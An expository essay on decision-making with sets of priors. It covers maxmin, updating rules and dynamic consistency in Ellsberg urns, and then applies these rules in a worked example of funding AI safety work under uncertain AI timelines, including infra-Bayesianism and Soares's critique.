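People have to act even when their priors disagree, so Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) give one person two preference relations in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*. A preference is objectively rational if the person can convince others that it is right, so "objective" here means agreement between people rather than truth. A preference is subjectively rational if others cannot convince the person that it is wrong.

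The objective relation may be incomplete, but it ranks all constant acts and satisfies full independence. Together with transitivity, monotonicity and continuity, these conditions yield the unanimity rule: *f* is objectively at least as good as *g* exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in a set C. The economist Truman Bewley had proposed a similar rule in 1986. The subjective relation ranks all acts and satisfies only certainty independence. Two axioms connect the relations:

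- **Consistency:** if *f* is objectively at least as good as *g*, it is also subjectively at least as good.
- **Caution:** if an uncertain act is not objectively at least as good as a constant act, the constant act is subjectively at least as good.

Given the conditions on each relation, the two axioms hold exactly when the person's final choices follow maxmin over the same set C. Uncertainty aversion follows from Caution, so it need not be an axiom. Gilboa and colleagues also prove that if the person strictly prefers the constant act whenever Caution applies, certainty independence and monotonicity of the subjective relation follow from the other axioms.

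The bet on X illustrates the axioms. Nobody can prove that it is at least as good as a sure 0.41, because *p* might be 0.4, so the person defaults to the sure amount. The bet is better than a sure 0.39 under every prior, so Consistency requires the person to take it. The same reasoning applies to amounts ever closer to 0.4, so the bet's value must be 0.4.

All of the rule's pessimism comes from Caution. Gilboa and colleagues call this axiom much more demanding than Consistency and accept that it makes the rule extreme if C represents hard evidence. If the default were instead to take the uncertain act unless the constant act is provably at least as good, the rule would score each act by its highest expected utility. Without either default, Consistency still allows maxmin over a smaller set inside C, or expected utility under a single prior from C. The 2010 theorem thus explains how someone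 could get from disputed evidence to a maxmin decision, but it gives no new reason for caution to a person who does not already favour certainty.

### Learning can reverse a choice

A person with one prior can use Bayes' rule to learn from evidence. They rule out the states that the evidence excludes and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The simplest extension to a set of priors is prior-by-prior updating, which applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set.

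Another of Ellsberg's urns holds red, black and yellow balls. The chance of red is exactly 1/3. The chance of black, *b*, is between 1/6 and 1/2, and yellow has the remaining 2/3 − *b*. Someone will draw a ball and announce whether it is yellow. Each bet below pays 1 if it wins, so its maxmin score is its lowest chance of winning.

| Bet | Score at first | After "not yellow" | After "yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
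| Red | 1/3 | 2/5 | 0 |
| Black | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Given that the ball is not yellow, the chance that it is black is *b*/(*b* + 1/3), which runs from 1/3 to 3/5. The chance that it is red therefore runs from 2/5 to 2/3.

At first the person strictly prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". If they are told "not yellow", they prefer "red or yellow", and if they are told "yellow", both bets win. Their preferences are dynamically inconsistent because they strictly prefer "black or yellow" now but can foresee that they won't after either announcement. The chance of "black or yellow" is exactly 2/3 because fewer black balls means more yellow ones. Once yellow is ruled out, the yellow balls no longer offset the uncertainty about black.

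This reversal cannot occur with a single prior. The initial difference in value between the bets equals the probability of "not yellow" multiplied by the difference in value after "not yellow" is announced, so the two differences have the same sign.

Changing the updating rule does not fully solve the problem. In Ellsberg's pattern, people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Once they learn that the ball is not yellow, both choices are between red and black. A person who considers only what can still happen must rank red and black the same way in both choices, and so cannot keep both earlier strict preferences. Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* describes the general conflict between two requirements. Consequentialism means judging the remaining options only by what can still happen, and dynamic consistency means remaining willing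 to carry out the plan that looked best at the start. Together they are equivalent to the sure-thing principle combined with Savage's method of updating. Ellsberg's choices violate the sure-thing principle, so anyone who makes them has to relax at least one of the two requirements.

### What consistency costs

One remedy is to choose a complete plan at the start and stick to it. The person takes "black or yellow" and keeps it after learning "not yellow", although they would choose red under their updated priors. Hanany and Klibanoff's *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) adjusts the beliefs to support the plan. Its rules apply Bayes' rule to a subset of the priors, and the subset depends on the choice problem as well as the news.

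Siniscalchi describes one of these rules, which in this urn keeps only the priors that favour the original plan. If the plan was "black or yellow", it keeps values of *b* of 1/3 or more, and the chance of black after "not yellow" is between 1/2 and 3/5. If the plan was to bet on red alone rather than black alone, it keeps values of 1/3 or less, and the chance of black is between 1/3 and 1/2. The urn and the news are the same in both cases, but the person's beliefs about black depend on a prize for yellow that they can no longer win.

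Another remedy is to use the news to decide which priors to keep. Prior-by-prior updating can prevent learning altogether. For example, if one prior in the set is certain that 10 of an urn's 100 balls are black, it stays in the set, unchanged, even if the next 50 draws with replacement are all black. Maximum-likelihood updating, at the other extreme, keeps only the priors that gave the observed event its highest probability. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, studies rules in between, which keep a prior if the probability it gave the event is at least a fraction ρ of the highest probability any prior gave it. In Kovach's example, three forecasters give an investor probabilities of 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12 that the economy is not growing, and the investor then learns that it is not. Maximum likelihood discards the first two forecasters, although the second was nearly as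 accurate as the third, whereas ρ = 0.8 removes only the first.

In the three-colour urn, a person with any ρ above 2/3 sticks with "black or yellow". But with the same ρ, someone who at first preferred red to black switches to black after the report "not yellow", so one inconsistency replaces another. The order of the evidence can also matter, because a prior that fails the test after one report is dropped for good, even if it predicted the whole series of reports well. Kovach proves that only prior-by-prior updating is certain to avoid this dependence on order.

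Epstein and Schneider (2003) restrict the set of priors instead. They prove that maxmin preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if the set is rectangular and the person updates it prior by prior. A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of its probabilities for the next piece of news with its probabilities conditional on that news. Gilboa and Marinacci compare this to a kind of independence, because what happens now doesn't help the person decide which prior to trust next. With rectangular sets, economists can solve long problems one period at a time, working backwards from the last.

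The urn's original set is not rectangular. The chance of "not yellow" runs from 1/2 to 5/6, and the chance of black given "not yellow" runs from 1/3 to 3/5, but each value of *b* fixes both. Allowing all combinations gives these scores:

Black or yellow: 1 − (5/6 × 2/3) = 4/9

Red or yellow: 1 − (5/6 × 3/5) = 1/2

The person now prefers "red or yellow" both before and after the announcement, which restores consistency but reverses the original Ellsberg preference. The larger set also allows the chance of red to be anything from 1/5 to 5/9, although the person knows it is 1/3. Rectangularity ensures consistency only for a particular sequence of news. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* notes that Epstein and Schneider had to limit the events a person could learn about, because otherwise their requirement would have reduced maxmin to expected utility.

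Lim (2026) writes in *Partially Identified Ambiguity* that statisticians still disagree about whether to plan ahead or update first. Lim proves that when all priors agree on the probability of each possible result, minimising after prior-by-prior updating is equivalent to planning with an enlarged, rectangular set of priors. In one example, a policy's effect in a study population is −2 or 2 with equal probability, and its effect in the target population is within 1 of that. The expected effect in the target population is also 0 under every prior.

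If the study shows without error which case holds, the lowest expected effect is −3 after bad news and 1 after good news. These average −1, which is not the expected effect under any original prior. The two minimums come from different priors, one with expected effects of −3 and 3 and the other with −1 and 1. Lim recommends updating first only when averaging the updated sets gives back the original set.

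### Is the inconsistency irrational?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) that these difficulties count against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. People who try to preserve those choices over time either respond to irrelevant sunk costs or avoid free information, and most economists would consider both absurd. The sunk-cost problem arises when people adjust their beliefs to fit a plan. If someone could pay beforehand to make yellow a winning colour, their bet after learning that the ball is not yellow could depend on whether they had paid.

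Aversion to information arises when people update prior by prior and foresee their later choices. Suppose a person can choose between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow" either now or after the announcement. If they choose now, they get a bet worth 2/3. If they wait, they know they will pick red after "not yellow", so waiting gives them "red or yellow", worth 1/2. They would therefore give up something to avoid hearing the announcement.

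Sometimes every possible message widens the range of probabilities for an event, an effect statisticians call dilation. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and X again has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, independent of the coin. Someone then reports whether "heads" and X are both true or both false, or whether only one is true. The probability of heads was exactly 0.5, but after either report it is between 0.4 and 0.6. A maxmin chooser who preferred a bet on heads to a sure 0.45 will therefore switch to the sure 0.45 after either report.

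Siniscalchi replies that avoiding the announcement does not show that a person dislikes information, because choosing now also commits them to what they currently prefer. If they could commit to any plan, information could never hurt them, because they could plan to ignore it.

In a variation on the urn, the information is worth more to someone who can commit to a plan than to someone who cannot. Without the announcement, the person can bet on "red or yellow", worth 1/2, or on black alone, worth 1/6. With it, they could plan to bet on black after "not yellow" and on yellow after "yellow", a plan worth 2/3. The information is therefore worth 1/6 to someone who can commit. Someone who cannot commit will choose red after "not yellow" and end up with 1/2, the same as without the announcement.

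Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated an appeal to commitment. They argue that a smoker who throws away cigarettes is resisting a physical craving, whereas a set of priors is a tool for thinking that people can change when they dislike its results. Siniscalchi answers that the preferences at issue are the ones that survive such reflection. On this view, someone who has seen the reversal and still endorses both preferences has made no further mistake, and calling them irrational merely expresses a taste for dynamic consistency. But Siniscalchi shares some of the critics' misgivings about letting past options shape present beliefs.

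The reply rebuts the charge that such people dislike information as such. But a person who cannot avoid the announcement or bind themselves in advance still ends up with a bet they initially valued at 1/2 when one they valued at 2/3 was available. Hill notes that defenders of multiple priors weigh such drawbacks against being able to let the quality of evidence affect choice, which expected utility under a single prior does not allow.

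Nehring agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the literature had not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational responses to ambiguity, but he does not return to a single prior. He argues that people should seek choices that are robust across the reasonable priors instead of avoiding ambiguity for its own sake. On his account, whether a choice is robust depends on the other options available, so a rational person may violate standard conditions of consistency between menus.

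## Using a set of priors for AI timelines

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect on the world. Forecasters disagree about them by decades, so they are a natural test for a rule that uses a set of priors instead of one. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the forecasts available early that year. Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power had central estimates in the 2030s. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Some leaders of AI companies expected human-level AI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to prepare for a range of futures instead of optimising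 for one date.

### One wide distribution or several

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) recommends a single distribution wide enough to reflect the disagreement. Individual experts' distributions are already wide. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's forecast is for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His median is 2038, and he gives it a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years.

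Someone who takes this advice has one prior and can maximise expected utility. Ord's case for hedging does not depend on ambiguity either. He wants governments and academics to work on early arrival more than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. That is a claim about how much the work would achieve, so it belongs in the utilities. He also thinks people who already work on AI risk may neglect slow projects. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and a 1 in 5 chance that it comes too late still leaves 80% of its expected value. A maxmin chooser who allowed any probability from 0.2 to 0.5 that the book comes too late would count only 50% of that value.

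In *Should you go with your best guess?*, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that people should sometimes suspend judgment about which of two outcomes is more likely, and represent their beliefs with a set of distributions instead of a single one. Widening a distribution isn't the same, because even a very wide one gives an exact probability that AI arrives by 2031. If a forecaster has good reasons to reject a median of 2100 but none for preferring 2035 to 2040, the set would include distributions with medians of 2035 and 2040. DiGiovanni adds that the record of precise forecasts in fields such as geopolitics doesn't settle how precise beliefs should be, especially about events unlike any in that record.

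DiGiovanni starts from maximality, which rejects an option only if another is better under every prior. No published work seems to apply maxmin itself to AI timelines, so the example below is invented.

### A worked example

Let *p* be the probability that transformative AI arrives within five years, and suppose the evidence supports any value from 0.2 to 0.5. A funder can pay for near-term work, which is worth 10 if AI comes early and 2 if it comes late, or for long-term work, which is worth 1 if AI comes early and 8 if it comes late. The funder can also split the budget, and the value of each kind of work is proportional to the share spent on it.

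| Plan | AI early | AI late | Expected value if *p* = 0.2 | If *p* = 0.5 | Maxmin score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term work | 10 | 2 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Long-term work | 1 | 8 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 7/15 near-term, 8/15 long-term | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Maxmin selects the split, which is worth 5.2 no matter when AI arrives. Maximality permits every division of the budget, because near-term work does better when *p* is above 0.4 and long-term work does better when it is below.

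A funder with one prior has no reason to divide the budget here unless *p* is exactly 0.4. Ord suggests that a mixture of several experts' distributions would be a reasonable forecast. If two experts say 0.2 and 0.5, an equal mixture gives 0.35, and the whole budget goes to long-term work. Keeping both experts' priors in a set leads instead to the split, which moves almost half the money away from long-term work.

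The recommendation also depends on the set's upper limit on *p*. If the funder decides that *p* cannot exceed 0.35, long-term work is worth at least 5.55 and maxmin puts the whole budget into it. If the limit is 0.41, maxmin splits the budget again, and the split stays the same for any limit from there up to 1. A funder with a single prior faces the same threshold and moves the whole budget when *p* crosses it, so sensitivity alone is no reason to prefer a single prior. But forecasters usually know more about the middle of a range than about its upper limit, and under maxmin the upper limit determines the recommendation.

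Much of this jump comes from assuming that results grow in proportion to spending. Suppose a share *x* of the budget yields √*x* of the full value, so that doubling the spending on one kind of work raises its results by only about 41%. Then even a funder with one prior divides the budget, giving 23% to near-term work at *p* = 0.2 and 64% at *p* = 0.5. The table shows the near-term share under each rule as the upper limit on *p* rises, with the lower limit fixed at 0.2. It includes minimax regret, applied to shortfalls in expected value, for comparison.

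| Rule | Limit 0.30 | Limit 0.35 | Limit 0.41 | Limit 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, proportional results | 0% | 0% | 47% | 47% |
| Minimax regret, proportional results | 0% | 0% | 5% | 33% |
| Maxmin, diminishing results | 36% | 43% | 43% | 43% |

When returns diminish, a maxmin funder whose upper limit is 0.5 makes the same choice as someone with a single prior of about 0.354. Most large programmes probably face diminishing returns, so the case for dividing money between early and late scenarios does not depend on adopting maxmin. One way to hedge is to prepare work that is useful under any timeline. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, treats a broad range of timelines as plausible and concludes that developers need safety measures they can deploy whenever necessary.

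### When the direction of an effect is unclear

In the funding example, both kinds of work do some good. DiGiovanni is more concerned with actions that might do harm. A pause in AI development could give safety research time to catch up, or it could hand the lead to less careful developers. A person might find no good reason to think that a pause lowers the overall risk of catastrophe, or that it raises the risk. A little more evidence may not settle the question, just as a small bonus did not settle the choice between bets that maximality left unranked. In an example from *Should you go with your best guess?*, someone who has suspended judgment about a pause may still have no view after an open letter supporting it grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000.

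If most efforts to improve the far future are like this, people are clueless about which of them help. Maximality then permits a very wide range of actions. DiGiovanni accepts this and suggests choosing among the permitted actions on other grounds, such as a duty to address present atrocities.

Maxmin always gives a ranking, but the ranking can depend on small, arbitrary differences in the limits of the set. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is between 10% and 40% without a pause and between 5% and 45% with one. Maxmin ranks the pause lower because 45% is worse than 40%. If the upper figure for a pause fell to 39%, maxmin would rank the pause higher. DiGiovanni concedes that the exact limits of a set are partly arbitrary, but replies that a set is still less arbitrary than a single number. This reply defends maximality better than maxmin, because shifting the limits by a few points can reverse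 maxmin's ranking, while maximality would still give no verdict on the pause.

### A prior under which nothing helps

Some people think that advanced AI may lead to disaster whatever anyone does. Suppose the funder adds a prior that assigns probability 1 to this, and every plan is worth 0 under it. Every plan then scores 0, and maxmin is indifferent between them. Trivial differences can also decide the choice. If spending the money on parties is worth 0.01 in every case, including disaster, maxmin ranks the parties above all the research.

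One possible solution is infra-Bayesianism, which *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* introduces as a mathematical framework for studying learning and intelligence, developed from Vanessa Kosoy's research on AI alignment. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that a learner cannot contain an exact model of a world more complex than itself, so an ordinary prior gives the true description of the world zero probability. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. In the simplest version, each hypothesis is a set of distributions, and the agent scores actions by maxmin over that set. The agent can also give ordinary probabilities to the hypotheses and average their scores.

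Suppose the funder gives 95% to the hypothesis that work helps and *p* is between 0.2 and 0.5, and 5% to the hypothesis that nothing helps. The split budget scores 0.95 × 5.2 + 0.05 × 0 = 4.94. Long-term work scores 4.275, near-term work 3.42 and the parties 0.01. The hypothesis that nothing helps lowers every research plan's score by 5%, so it cannot change their order.

This is still maxmin, but with a more carefully built set. The weighted average of the two worst cases equals the worst case over all priors that combine 95% of a distribution from the first hypothesis with 5% of one from the second. Disaster is not certain under any of these priors. A less exact limit on the chance that nothing helps would also work. If that chance could be anything up to 90%, whatever the date, the research plans would keep a tenth of their original scores and stay in the same order. The difficulty remains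 only for someone who cannot exclude from the set a prior under which disaster is certain and unavoidable.

Infra-Bayesians use the worst case because it provides a guarantee. If the agent can learn which of its hypotheses holds, in the long run it does at least as well as that hypothesis guarantees. This is useful to an agent that acts many times and learns from the results, but it is of little use to a funder who must commit the money before transformative AI arrives and will see it arrive only once.

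### Soares's case against the rule

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued in 2014 that maxmin fails to provide the caution that attracts people to it. In his main example, a person faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B. Drawer B pays $2 in the worse box and $10 in the better one. In the worse box, drawer A loses $1,000 with 99% probability, but a rare, large prize raises its average payoff above $2. Maxmin is cautious only about which box the person faces. It assumes the worse box, then compares the drawers by their average payoffs, so it chooses drawer A despite the likely loss.

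Soares would express caution through the utilities, by making a large loss count for more than its dollar value. A maxmin chooser can do the same, since the 1989 theorem does not specify the utility function, and would then refuse drawer A. Although the example shows that ambiguity aversion does not protect people from ruin, it does not show that they should ignore ambiguity.

Another of his examples is a tennis match that has already been played. A person thinks the probability that Anabel won should be either 0 or 1, but has no idea which. If they follow the maxmin rule, they will refuse a bet at a billion to one on whichever player they like, because either choice might be certain to lose. This is absurd. But as with the earlier bets for and against an event of unknown probability, they can accept if they toss a fair coin to pick the player and stick with the result.

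Soares's deeper complaint is that the rule divides uncertainty into two kinds without a good reason. If someone does not know how a coin is weighted, the rule takes the worst case over the possible weightings but averages over which side the coin lands on. For timelines, the funder likewise takes the worst case over *p* but averages over early and late arrival once *p* is fixed.

The best reply, from a reader of Soares's argument, bases the division between ordinary probability and the worst case on the limits of computation. A reasoner may have a good prior in principle but be able to prove only that an action's expected utility lies between two bounds. The reasoner then uses ordinary probability for whatever they can calculate and assumes the worst case within the bounds. This would make the division principled, but nobody can calculate such bounds for transformative AI, so forecasters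 would still have to choose them by judgment. The same reader doubted that computational limits explain most everyday ambiguity aversion, which might be a bias.

Soares agrees that people should assume the worst when an opponent controls the outcome. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes such a case, in which a powerful predictor called Omega picks one of two yes-or-no questions and offers a bet that pays $1.10 for a correct answer and costs $1 for a wrong one. Each question is equally likely to have either answer, so the bet looks favourable. But someone who guesses has a 3 in 4 chance of being wrong about at least one question, and Omega can ask that one, for an average loss of 47.5 cents. An infra-Bayesian agent considers every way Omega might choose the question and declines the bet. Worst-case reasoning may suit competition between AI developers, who respond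 to each other's plans, but nobody chooses the arrival date of transformative AI to defeat a particular funder.

### What the worst case costs

Regulators face a similar choice about new technologies. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) discusses the older maximin rule, which compares the worst outcomes of the options without using probabilities. He rejects the common objection that the rule requires infinite aversion to risk, because that objection presupposes probabilities that regulators may not have. He objects instead that avoiding the worst case can mean giving up too much. A society that spent heavily to remove every potential catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left to address very bad hazards that it knows are 90% likely. Removing the worst-case scenarios from AI would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety.

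Sunstein thinks maximin makes the most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and following the rule does not cause very large losses. He still considers strong protective measures reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples.

The funding example does not clearly meet those conditions. Compared with long-term work alone, the split gains 0.7 if *p* is 0.5 and loses 1.4 if *p* is 0.2. Maxmin ignores the 1.4. If falling from 5.2 to 4.5 meant a much greater chance of human extinction, giving up the 1.4 could be sensible, but the utilities should then already reflect that risk.

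Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) argue in *Tough enough?* that maxmin gives extreme priors too much influence. Suppose one plan has an expected value of 3 if AI probably comes very soon or very late and 9 if it probably comes in between, while another plan has an expected value of 3.1 in all three cases. Maxmin chooses the second plan because its lowest expected value is 0.1 higher, even though the first plan is better by 5.9 in the middle case.

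Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust satisficing as an alternative, drawing on methods that RAND researchers developed for long-term policy. A planner sets a standard for what is good enough and prefers the option that meets it under the largest share of the priors. They compare this to approval voting, in which each voter may support several candidates. Counting only the priors under which an option is best would resemble an ordinary election, where two similar candidates can split the vote and let a less popular one win.

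Suppose the funder gives equal weight to all values of *p* from 0.2 to 0.5. If the standard is that a plan must be worth at least 5, near-term work meets it over 42% of the range, long-term work over 76%, and the 7/15 split over the whole range. If the standard is 5.5, the split never meets it, and long-term work does best, meeting it over 52% of the range. The choice under robust satisficing therefore depends on the standard rather than, as with maxmin, on the edge of the set.

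It also needs a way to measure shares of the set, and equal weights look like a probability distribution over priors. If they are one, the funder could average the priors into a single *p* of 0.35 and maximise expected utility. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the weights are not probabilities if no prior in the set is correct, because there would be nothing for the probabilities to be about. They are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because researchers who use these methods often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that a correct prior exists.
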